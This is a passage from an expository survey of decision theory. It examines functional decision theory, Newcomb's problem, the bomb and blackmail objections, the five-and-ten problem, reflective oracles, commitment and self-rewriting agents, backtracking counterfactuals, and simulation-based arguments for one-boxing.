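Some logicians add impossible worlds to the account, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) contributes to the logic of conditionals with impossible antecedents. Such a logic determines which inferences are valid, but an FDT agent also has to know what else to change when she changes the output, specifically whether the predictor's copy of the function changes too or arithmetic fails only in her own reasoning.

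Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of what depends on the agent's decision function. They therefore make the graph G an input to the theory, so someone must first draw the arrows from the function to everything that depends on it. Researchers can discover causal arrows through observation and experiment, but they don't yet have a method for discovering these logical ones. The $11,000 therefore depends on an arrow that Yudkowsky and Soares included because it seemed right.

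They call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a theory of how predictions of her would differ if her procedure returned something else, not a theory of every impossible supposition. The comparison with mathematicians works best while the agent is unsure what her procedure will return, because mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. It helps less if she understands FDT well enough to be almost certain that she will take one box.

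Yudkowsky also argues that other theories have the same problem. A causal agent facing a perfect predictor imagines a world where the prediction fails just this once, which he knows is impossible. A timeless agent imagines impossible worlds too, but she doesn't know which they are until she has decided. This complaint is fair for perfect predictors, but with a fallible one, a causal agent imagines only that the predictor made a mistake, which is possible.

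Yudkowsky also argues that a timeless agent can test her predictions. If a two-boxer thinks that he would find an empty box even if he took only that one, he can try it once out of curiosity, and he will probably find a million dollars. A causal theorist would want a different test, because this one only confirms the undisputed fact that people who take one box usually get rich. In the causal theorist's test, some outside force that the predictor didn't foresee would make the two-boxer take only one box.

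### When a predictor runs the agent's procedure

Few predictors would have an exact copy of the agent's procedure. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that FDT's recommendation is deeply indeterminate in such cases. Suppose a gene influences how people choose, and a machine fills the box for everyone who has it. The gene is like the lesion, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. Now suppose a person looks at the gene, infers how its carriers will choose, and fills the same boxes. This person is a predictor, so perhaps the agent should take one box. MacAskill thinks it is arbitrary for FDT's recommendation to depend on whether the gene's influence passes through another agent, and there are many possible cases in between.

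Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect models. The outputs of two calculators with different designs still depend on the same sum, and a fault in one calculator weakens the connection without removing it. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent can be very unsure about the predictor's method and still do better by one-boxing. As with Spohn's graph, a probability of about one in a thousand that the predictor models her procedure is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs, Ann gains 1 by cooperating if Bob runs her procedure and loses 1 if his choice is independent, so cooperating is better only if she is more than 50% sure that he runs it. This helps an agent who is unsure whether someone else runs or models her procedure, but MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether they do.

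Resemblance alone may not be enough either. Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, points out that two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently. The choices of two similar people may also be independent if they choose on a whim, though this is less likely if they reason carefully.

### Advice that costs the person who follows it

The most common objection to FDT concerns agents who can already see what the predictor did. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put a million dollars in one of them if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million. Taking both boxes would give the agent $1,001,000 and taking one would give $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents both take two.

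An FDT agent's observation determines which variable she sets. When she sees a full box, she asks what her procedure should return for the observation "full". If it returns "one box", she will find the box full 99% of the time and take the thousand when it is empty, for an average of $990,010. If it returns "both boxes", the average is $11,000. So she takes one box and leaves the $1,000 she can see.

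MacAskill objects that this breaks a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. In his example, an agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn him to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that he would take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining all this.

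An FDT agent chooses left, even though he can see a bomb there. If his decision procedure returns "right", he nearly always loses $100. If it returns "left", there is a bomb in only one of 10²⁴ cases, so left is better unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But in this case he can already see the bomb, so choosing left will kill him, and he won't benefit from the cases in which there is no bomb.

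Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also thinks the theory gives bad advice. One of his examples is a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz objects that the man exists whatever he chooses, so having children would only make him miserable.

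Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case. A blackmailer threatens an agent with $1,000,000 of damage unless she pays $1,000, and almost never sends the threat to people who would refuse. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens such people 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than paying. So the agent refuses even when she has received the threat and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so she would pay.

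Their reply uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is very good at detecting lies. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so CDT and EDT agents wouldn't pay, and she leaves them to die. Many people think he should pay. Yet his situation has the same structure as that of the agent who sees a full box.

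Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that FDT agents do at least as well as their rivals in every fair problem, meaning one where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they follow. They say they don't yet have a precise definition of fairness.

These replies show that FDT picks a good policy, which MacAskill and Schwarz could accept. They object that following the policy is bad for the person already facing the bomb or the letter, who isn't helped by a good average across other situations. Two-boxers object to taking only the opaque box for the same reason, although they can't see what is in it. Someone who wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem but avoid the bomb could use EDT, because once they see the bomb, their choice gives no further evidence about where it is.

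### A reward for choosing irrationally

An agent who reasons about her own choice may also run into contradictions. In Gaifman's puzzle, Adam can take either one box or two, each containing $10. A perfectly trustworthy man then promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally.

Taking one box seems irrational, so Adam is tempted to take one and collect $110. But if he expects the bonus, taking one box is rational, and he won't get the bonus. Taking both must then be the irrational choice, which would bring him $120. But if he takes both for that reason, that choice is rational too, and he again gets no bonus.

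Gaifman compares this with the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. His solution is for Adam to ignore the promise and take the $20. Adam can't count the promise among his reasons while he deliberates, but it still has meaning for others. If he takes one box on a whim, an onlooker can see that he has earned the bonus, and Adam will be pleasantly surprised.

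A bonus for choosing rationally creates no contradiction, but Adam can't use it as a reason for his choice. He takes both boxes because together they hold $20, and he also receives the $100 bonus. If the second box were hard to open, he shouldn't pay a locksmith $11 to get the $10 out of it, because that would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

A more realistic case concerns a woman called Eve, who is thinking of lending money to a friend. By her own estimate, the loan has an expected value of 8.9, where refusing is worth 0. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting people, estimates the value at −3.3 and advises against it. She also predicts that Eve will lend the money anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's estimate a weight of 0.8, so the loan is worth

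0.2 × 8.9 − 0.8 × 3.3 = −0.86,

and she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction. If that lowers the weight to 0.7, the loan is worth 0.36 and Eve should lend. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, so she should refuse after all.

Gaifman concludes that Eve can't follow an expert's advice and also treat her response to it as evidence of how good the expert is. She should set the second prediction aside and refuse. Under his general rule, the acyclicity principle, an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act and its alternatives, but not to her choosing among them. He makes an exception for acts meant as signals, such as meeting a friend at the airport so that the friend will know one chose to come. Spohn's ban on act credences follows from the principle, because an estimate of how likely one is to choose an act refers to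 the choosing.

The principle also seems to exclude FDT. Gaifman considers the argument that twins should cooperate because they reason alike, and calls it cyclic because, if it is good, the other twin will follow it and cooperate, and then it is better to defect. An FDT agent doesn't take that last step, because she supposes each answer in turn and compares the results, without ever using her expected answer as a premise. Her reasons refer to her own choosing, which Gaifman forbids, but her calculation ends, so a ban on all such references may be broader than is needed to avoid the paradoxes.

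Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that an agent who has watched many rounds, including her own, can't honestly say that her choice has no bearing on what is in the box. She can therefore use the probability of the million given each act without relying on any reason that refers to her own choosing.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Trouble returns when an agent can prove things about her own behaviour. The five-and-ten problem, which became well known among researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns a program that can take either $5 or $10. The program has access to its own code and to the rules of the offer. It searches for a proof of this statement, which we can call S:

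"If the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

If it finds a proof, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. This looks like a cautious way to make sure of the larger sum, but the program takes $5, provided that its search goes on for long enough:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program will find it and take $5.
2. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It won't take $10. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
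4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The program's proof system can establish this by examining the code.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S.
6. So there is a proof of S, and the program finds it and takes $5.

The program's logic is valid and S is true, but only because the program never takes $10. This approach is a simple attempt to supply the account that FDT lacks, by letting an agent believe whatever she can prove about what follows from each answer. It fails because almost anything follows from an answer she provably won't give.

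One repair is to add a rule that the program immediately takes any option it proves it won't take. The rules of the offer imply that it gets $10 if it takes $10. If it could also prove that it would get $0 by taking $10, it could prove that it won't take $10, and the new rule would make it take $10. A consistent proof system that correctly describes the program therefore can't contain the proof that taking $10 yields $0. But the repair relies on the program being set to take even a bad option if it proves it won't take it, and it guarantees only that this kind of misleading proof won't occur.

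An EDT agent can have a similar problem with probabilities. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, she can take $1 or $100, and she believes that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disturbed her brain, which means a $1,000 hospital bill. Taking the $100 then has an expected value of −$900, so she takes the $1. Her belief is correct because it leads her to take the $1 whenever no cosmic ray interferes. An FDT agent takes the $100, since in her graph cosmic rays don't depend on what her decision procedure returns.

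### What reflective oracles repair

A program that tries to predict itself by running itself may never finish, and a program that does the opposite of whatever someone predicts will refute any definite prediction it can read. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way around both problems called a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program returns 1 with a probability above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. The oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below the threshold, but it may answer at random when the two are equal.

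A program could ask an oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle can meet all these requirements at once, using the same kind of mathematics used to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

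Agents with access to such an oracle can form consistent beliefs about one another and about themselves. They also have no trouble choosing between $5 and $10 if they ask what the offer would pay when given each act as an input, since they then don't have to suppose that their own code returns something it doesn't.

One drawback is that no ordinary computer program can fully carry out what the oracle does. Many different oracles also meet the requirements. For example, if a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1, and then does what the oracle predicts, yes and no are both correct answers. Agents who consult different oracles may therefore fail to agree.

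Consistency also does not determine how many boxes to take. Suppose the predictor asks the oracle what an agent will do. A CDT agent keeps the prediction fixed while he compares his acts, so he takes both boxes. The oracle foresees this, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and everyone's beliefs are correct. If the agent instead used FDT, his graph would have an arrow from his decision procedure to the prediction. The oracle could then foresee, just as consistently, that he would take one box, and he would find the million.

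In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), agents predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe, so each action can be evidence of what similar agents will do. This lets them cooperate in new ways, as two EDT agents can in the prisoner's dilemma.

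## Causal arguments for one box that leave the decision out of the model

Spohn adds the agent's decision to the causal model, and FDT adds the output of the agent's decision procedure. CDT may not need either addition to recommend one box. It does so if the agent believes that something he can do now would cause the million to be in the opaque box. For example, he might act before the predictor examines him. Her prediction might depend on his choice in the sense relevant to CDT, even though she made it earlier. Or he might be a copy that the predictor is running to find out what the original agent will do.

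### Buying a constraint

Suppose the agent hears about the boxes on Monday, the predictor examines him on Tuesday, and he chooses on Wednesday. On Monday somebody offers him a time lock that would keep the transparent box shut until Thursday. If he accepts, he can take only the opaque box, and the predictor will see the lock.

If she is right 99% of the time, he can expect $990,000 with the lock. Without it he will take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and can expect $11,000. He should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the lock. Ordinary CDT supports this because the lock causes the predictor to fill the box. On Wednesday the same lock would leave him $1,000 worse off whatever is in the opaque box, so he would pay nothing for it.

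This route to one box has three premises:

1. The agent knows about the problem before the predictor examines him.
2. He can buy a constraint that he can't undo later.
3. The constraint influences the prediction.

The usual version of Newcomb's problem includes neither an early warning nor a lock for sale. The third premise can also fail for an agent who acts early. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who bases her prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing the agent does after birth can influence her prediction, so CDT never recommends buying the lock.

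The lock has no decision node, but the agent still has to predict his own choice to know what the lock is worth. If he would take one box without it with probability s, and the predictor foresees his final act, the lock is worth $979,000 × (1 − s). Someone who is 60% sure he would take one box anyway should pay at most $391,600. The probability s is for a future act, so even Spohn's principle allows it. Unlike inner resolve, the lock still works if he changes his mind on Wednesday.

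### Rewriting oneself

A computer program that can change its own code doesn't need an external device to commit itself to a choice. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the program that a CDT agent would write if it expected that program to face Newcomb's problem.

Suppose a CDT program can rewrite itself at noon on Monday. It expects to face two predictors later in the week, each 99% accurate and each with her own pair of boxes. One copied its code on Sunday, and the other will copy it on Tuesday. Let p be the probability that Sunday's predictor filled her opaque box.

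| Rule written on Monday | Expected from Sunday's predictor | Expected from Tuesday's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 | $11,000 |
| Always take one box | 1,000,000 × p | $990,000 |
| Take one box only if the predictor read the code after Monday noon | 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 | $990,000 |

CDT recommends the last rule. Rewriting the program can affect what Tuesday's predictor finds, but Sunday's predictor has already copied the old code, so taking one box from her would only lose $1,000. The choice depends on when a predictor got her information, so the new program still takes both boxes if she makes her forecast on Friday from the code she copied on Sunday.

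The new program will always keep this exception, although it can infer that Sunday's predictor read the code of a two-boxer and almost certainly left her box empty. A one-boxer will find it absurd to treat two equally accurate predictors differently because of a date. A causal theorist will answer that the date determines whether the rewriting could have affected the prediction.

Causal theorists could also use the lock to defend CDT when its followers miss the million. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that it should not count against standard decision theory if it leads agents to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. By that standard, CDT is not at fault if its followers miss the million only when they have no chance to bind themselves in time. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that the standard has surprising implications for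 other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. The standard does seem too generous here, since people use a decision theory to choose among the options they have, which don't include a lock they can't buy.

### A government with the same problem

Economists call it time inconsistency when people want to bind themselves now against what they will prefer later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it for governments in 1977, and in 1982 Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter compared the government's position with Newcomb's problem. John Broome later explained the comparison using the money supply. An unexpected expansion of the money supply raises employment, but one the public expects causes only inflation.

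| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government doesn't expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

The government ranks its four outcomes the way the agent ranks $1,000,000, $0, $1,001,000 and $1,000. Expanding is better whatever the public expects. The public knows this and expects an expansion, so the government ends up with inflation. If it could bind itself not to expand, it would get the second-best result instead.

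The forum post *Newcomb’s problem is just a standard time consistency problem* concludes that there is no puzzle left for a new decision theory to solve, because the right answer depends on when the question is asked. Beforehand, the agent should commit himself to one box if he can, but once he is at the boxes he should take both. The post also objects that people who imagine the agent choosing his own program implicitly assume he can commit himself, since he can't change his decision after submitting the program.

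This accurately describes what CDT recommends at each time, but one-boxers mostly disagree with CDT about what to do when facing the boxes. On that question, the post repeats the dominance argument that the agent's choice can't change the atoms in the box. The comparison with governments doesn't add to that argument, but it does show that CDT's change of advice is common in decisions made over time, so the change alone is weak evidence that the theory is broken.

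### A predictor who might move second

The government plays against a public that has its own reasons for what it expects. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, treats the predictor as a player too. She wants only to be right, and the game has three steps:

1. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
2. The agent chooses without knowing what she did.
3. With probability p, in the agent's opinion, she sees his choice and can change what is in the box. Otherwise the contents stay as they were.

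If the predictor gets to act at the last step, she will make the contents match the agent's choice, so he gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and only $1,000 by two-boxing. If she doesn't, two-boxing is better by $1,000, as usual. Let p be the probability he gives to her acting at the last step. One-boxing is then better overall when p × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, so p must be above 0.001. The predictor knows p, so she can foresee his choice and prepare the right contents at the first step. She is therefore always right in equilibrium, and the agent gets either $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on how likely he thinks she is to act last.

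Attitudes to risk complicate this. Suppose the agent loves risk so much that he values each sum of money at its square, and that p is 0.001. If he expects a box that started empty, he should take one box, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of the million is worth more to him than a certain $1,000. If he expects a box that started full, he should take both and gamble that it stays full. In either case he wants to do the opposite of what the predictor predicted, so she can't be sure of being right.

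Weber's agent needs a belief about whether the predictor can still interfere, but he doesn't have to model his own decision. Causation in the argument runs forwards in time. In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, however, the probability p of interference is 0. The contents are already fixed, and Nozick's onlooker, who stares into the box for a week, would notice any change. Weber's result therefore applies to people who don't fully believe the story. Someone on a real game show may well think there is more than one chance in a thousand that the host is cheating, in which case CDT advises him to take one box.

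Weber also suggests how the predictor might have built her record of correct predictions. If people's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one person in a thousand will take both boxes, so a predictor who knows nothing about individuals can fill every box and be right 99.9% of the time. But unless the predictor really does move second, the rare two-boxer will then leave with $1,001,000, whereas in Newcomb's problem two-boxers nearly always find the box empty.

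### Whether the past would have been different

One can also argue for taking one box by granting that the predictor has already acted, but disputing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Suppose the agent took one box and found the million. Two-boxers say he would have had $1,001,000 if he had taken both, because the million was already there. But one could also say that the predictor would have foreseen that choice, so the agent would have had only $1,000. Philosophers call this second kind of reasoning backtracking, because it goes from a different act back to a different past.

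Stalnaker's formula for CDT uses conditionals of this kind, and if they backtrack, it gives the same values as EDT in Newcomb's problem. An agent can therefore keep the formula and take one box if backtracking is the right way to read the conditionals when he is choosing and if the predictor's success isn't luck. The usual story supports the second premise but doesn't settle the first.

Lewis rejected backtracking in ordinary contexts. He said that to see what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we should imagine a world just like ours until shortly before the act, when a "miracle", a local violation of natural law, changes what the person does. The prediction came before the miracle, so it stays the same. Terence Horgan replied in 1981 that in Newcomb's problem, keeping the predictor right matters more than keeping the past the same.

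Hoefer and colleagues develop Horgan's reply into a dilemma. If the miracle doesn't change the prediction, the predictor is wrong, contrary to her record. If it does, the box is empty and the two-boxer gets only $1,000. This is a problem for Lewis if the predictor can't be wrong, because then nobody can leave with $1,001,000. The dilemma is much weaker if the predictor is wrong once in a hundred times, because one would expect her to miss a miracle she had no chance to detect.

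Ordinary English doesn't settle the matter. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out that if we refuse to backtrack, a person who is going to take one box would be wrong to say, "If I were to two-box, the predictor would have predicted that I would", even if the predictor never makes mistakes. That result sounds wrong, but Lewis allowed that people backtrack in some contexts. It is also unclear how much depends on the conditionals. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer can accept backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument, but Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that Fischer's defence fails.

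The causal theorist's best reply is the smoking gene case, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who says "If the smoker abstained, he wouldn't have the gene" is also reasoning from an act back to its likely cause. If such conditionals may guide choice, the smoker should give up a harmless pleasure. A one-boxer who rejects this advice has to explain why, if the agent had acted differently, the prediction would have been different but the gene would not.

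Hoefer and colleagues rely on a link they see between a rational person's choice and the state of mind that the predictor examined. They agree that a friend who replaces the player at the last moment, without being interviewed, should take both boxes. They present their view as a small amendment to Spohn's, in which the common cause is the first stage of a long decision process rather than a decision already made. This clarifies the difference between the prediction and the gene, but it also puts the agent's deciding back into the model.

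They also imagine a version in which opening the transparent box usually opens a trap door under the million. They suspect that few two-boxers would touch the thousand dollars in this case, and think Newcomb's problem is closer to it than two-boxers admit. But a two-boxer can simply reply that opening the box here causes the million to fall.

### Causes from an agent's point of view

The philosopher Huw Price challenges that answer by arguing that people have the concept of a cause because they are agents. Roughly, to think that A causes B is to think that doing A would be a way of getting B. An agent judges this by how much more likely B would be if he freely did A. So if he has considered everything he knows and still thinks that taking one box makes the million far more likely, he should regard it as a way of getting the million. On this view, he needs the concept of a cause in order to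 use this kind of evidence, so CDT agrees with EDT.

Price thinks that causal theorists who reject this account have trouble explaining why causes should matter so much to a decision. He compares causes with chances. Suppose a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but a crystal ball that has never been wrong shows it landing heads. Lewis accepted that such evidence can override the known chance, so a person with the crystal ball should be confident of heads. Price finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's advice to ignore excellent evidence about the million because the choice can't affect whether the money is there.

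A causal theorist can reply that he doesn't ignore evidence about the million. If a crystal ball showed the box full, he would raise his probability for the million and still take both boxes. He sets aside only the evidence that his own choice would create. Lewis, quoted in *Decision and foreknowledge*, called cases where someone has evidence of the result of his own choice "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". The paper argues that these cases raise only old problems in a new form for a properly formulated CDT.

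Price also has to avoid implying that smoking is a way of getting the gene. He can appeal to the tickle defence, but that defence depends on what the smoker knows about his own craving. Price's argument for one-boxing therefore doesn't need a decision node, but it makes what counts as a cause depend on the standpoint of a deliberator who uses all his self-knowledge.

### Choosing when the laws determine the choice

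Lewis's miracles become a problem if the agent believes that the laws of nature determine everything he does. A different choice would then have required a different past or a broken law. Elga, himself a causal theorist, uses two decisions to show how serious this problem is.

Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that the agent thinks is 90% likely to be true. In the first decision, he raises his hand to say that D is true or keeps it down to say that D is false, and he cares only about being right. It seems obvious that he should raise it.

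Let H be the claim that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, guarantees that he will raise his hand today. The agent gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever he does, and another $1,000 if he keeps his hand down. He can't influence what happened in 1900, so the dominance argument for taking both boxes also implies that he should keep his hand down.

Elga proves that no theory can recommend both of these acts if it values an act by the results the agent expects on the supposition that he does it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all theories of this sort. Write P(D; up) for the probability of D on the supposition that the hand goes up, and so on. Then:

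1. P(D; up) ≤ P(H; up), because if D is true and he raises his hand, H must be true.
2. P(H; up) ≤ P(H; down), because otherwise a large enough prize for H would make it better to raise his hand.
3. P(H; down) ≤ P(not D; down), because if H is true and his hand stays down, D must be false.
4. P(not D; down) < P(D; up), because he prefers to bet on D.

Following the chain from beginning to end, P(D; up) would have to be less than itself.

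Suppose the agent keeps his probability for D at 0.9 whichever act he considers. By the first line, H is at least 90% likely if he raises his hand, and by the third it is at most 10% likely if he doesn't. Raising his hand is then worth at least $900,000, and keeping it down at most $101,000. An agent who holds the laws fixed must treat the past as depending on his choice, so he raises his hand, which is equivalent to taking one box.

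Elga lists several ways out but doesn't choose between them: one could say that people's choices influence the laws, say that the past depends on their choices, or value acts in some other way. Kment describes a bet on which a causal theorist who holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary accepts a guaranteed loss. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, looks for conditionals on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

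In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT by rejecting the assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both decisions. She uses Skyrms's idea that an agent's confidence about what he will do changes as he considers what he stands to gain. The prize for being right about D makes him expect to raise his hand, while the extra $1,000 makes him expect to keep it down. Each expectation is evidence about H, so his probabilities for H also differ between the two decisions. The second and fourth lines then concern different probabilities, so the chain no longer holds. This may rescue two-boxing, but it requires the agent to have credences about the acts he is considering.

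Elga's result has less force against two-boxing in Newcomb's problem itself. He defined H so that the agent can't act differently unless D or H changes, but a prediction is usually less tightly connected with the act. Even under the same laws, a different choice might require only a slight difference in a few molecules that the predictor never examined, so her prediction could stay the same. A causal theorist can therefore admit that the past would have been slightly different and still take both boxes, unless the predictor works from the complete state of the world. Some two-boxers don't rely on causal dominance. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to it and defend two-boxing by a principle about guidance and getting the most actual value.

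### Being the predictor's copy

A predictor might find out what someone will do by running a detailed simulation of him. The simulated person would see two boxes and hear the same story, so an agent in front of the boxes may have to ask whether he is the original or the copy. If he is the copy, the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet, and his choice will cause her to fill it or leave it empty.

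Suppose he thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If he is the copy, taking one box gains the original $1,000,000. If he is the original, it loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

The full values depend on what else he believes. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that a copy thinks the original is equally likely to take one box or two, and that an original thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

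| | If he is the copy | If he is the original | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,500 | $500,000 | $750,250 |
| Take both boxes | $500 | $501,000 | $250,750 |

Changing either assumption raises or lowers both figures in a column by the same amount, so the difference stays at $499,500. The agent doesn't need to predict his own choice, and no cause acts backwards in time. The copy chooses, the predictor fills the box, and the original chooses later. An FDT agent instead treats one answer as settling both choices through a logical connection.

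This argument has three premises:

1. The predictor runs a copy of the agent and fills the box if the copy takes one box.
2. The agent can't tell whether he is the copy.
3. The copy wants the original to have the money.

The usual version of Newcomb's problem includes none of them. The post admits that the third may be a weak point. A copy that cares only about itself has no reason to make the original rich, since it will probably stop existing once it has chosen. If nothing the copy does benefits it, and the agent is equally likely to be the copy or the original, one-boxing is worse by $500 on average. But at those odds, one-boxing is better if the copy values a dollar for the original even slightly more than a thousandth as much as an original values a dollar for himself. Someone designing an agent could easily build in that much concern.

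The post defends the first premise by claiming that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. If she couldn't follow some process in the agent's mind, he could use that process to make his choice unpredictable. This is plausible for an agent who is trying to escape prediction, but most people facing the boxes aren't. A predictor might do well by asking people whether they have studied philosophy. She wouldn't have to simulate anyone facing the choice, and an agent who knew her method would be certain that he was the original. Under CDT, he should then take both boxes. If he doesn't know her method, he should take one box if he thinks the probability that he is a copy is above 1/1,001.

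It isn't obvious how to calculate the probability that the agent is a copy. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. If it lands tails, she runs a copy of the agent and fills the box only if the copy one-boxes. She is right 75% of the time, so a one-boxing policy yields $750,000 on average and a two-boxing policy yields $251,000. There is one chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases, the best known of which is the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being a copy. "Thirders" give each of the three possible choosers equal weight, so the chance is 1/3.

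Both take one box here. But suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. The one-boxing policy still yields $750,000, against $650,000 for two-boxing. A thirder expects to gain 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 = $66,667 by taking one box, so CDT recommends the better policy. A halfer expects to lose $50,000 by taking one box, since 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000 = −$50,000, so CDT recommends taking both. Whether CDT recommends the better policy can therefore depend on the dispute between thirders and halfers, which is not about causes.

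Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no copy of him, because anything certain to act as he does should count as a copy for this purpose. They prove that, with suitable beliefs about who and where one is, CDT permits the best policy in a wide range of problems. The main condition is that other people's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. If it jumps suddenly, they show that in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind make CDT permit the best policy.

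However, CDT may also permit bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice without remembering the first time. Dorothea can think of each of Theodora's choices as depending on three simulations of Dorothea. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so a thirder is 6/7 sure that she is a simulation. CDT allows her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy. It also allows her always to defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy. In Newcomb's problem, if the prediction comes from an exact copy of the agent and she gives even odds to being that copy, CDT permits only one-boxing.

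The simulation argument has no decision node, but the agent must believe that someone may be simulating his mind, so he still reasons about his decision procedure. He must also remain unsure whether he is the original or the simulation. If he notices something that the simulation would have left out, he knows he is the original, and under CDT he should take both boxes.

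## Getting the million without a model of oneself

An agent who suspects that he is the predictor's copy is still thinking about his own decision procedure, but much simpler agents can get the million too. A one-line computer program that returns "one box" whatever it receives has no act credences, no decision node and no description of its own procedure. If the predictor is right about it 99% of the time, it can expect $990,000, the same as Spohn's agent and the FDT agent. An agent therefore doesn't need a model of its own decision to reach the near-maximal outcome. It is harder to say what such an agent has to do without, and whether it can arrive at one box without being built to.

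### A habit and a ledger

People can resemble this program. Someone whose parents taught him never to take two things when one will do may take the opaque box without deliberating. An inborn inclination to take one box can even succeed where an early decision fails, because a predictor who goes by a person's DNA at birth may be able to detect the inclination.

The habit gives him no reason for leaving the $1,000, and if asked, he can only answer that he always does that sort of thing. The habit also doesn't adapt when the problem changes. Suppose the predictor is still right 99% of the time but the transparent box holds $990,000. One-boxers then average $990,000 and two-boxers average $1,000,000, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The man with the habit still takes only the opaque box, which gets him $10,000 less on average.

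An agent who applies EDT to recorded frequencies can adapt. Suppose the predictor publishes the results of 1,000 earlier rounds of the original problem.

| | Players | Found the million | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 500 | 495 | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 500 | 5 | $11,000 |

The agent reads the last column and takes one box. If the transparent box had held $990,000, he would have taken both on the ledger's evidence. He has to assume that he resembles the people in the ledger, but patients make the same kind of assumption when they rely on a medical trial. He doesn't need an opinion about how he will decide or how likely he is to choose either option.

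Recorded frequencies mislead him in the smoking-gene case. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes an observational study of 1,000 people in which smokers get cancer more often. With made-up numbers, it might look like this:

| | Smokers who get cancer | Abstainers who get cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| People with the gene | 450 of 450 | 50 of 50 |
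| People without the gene | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 |

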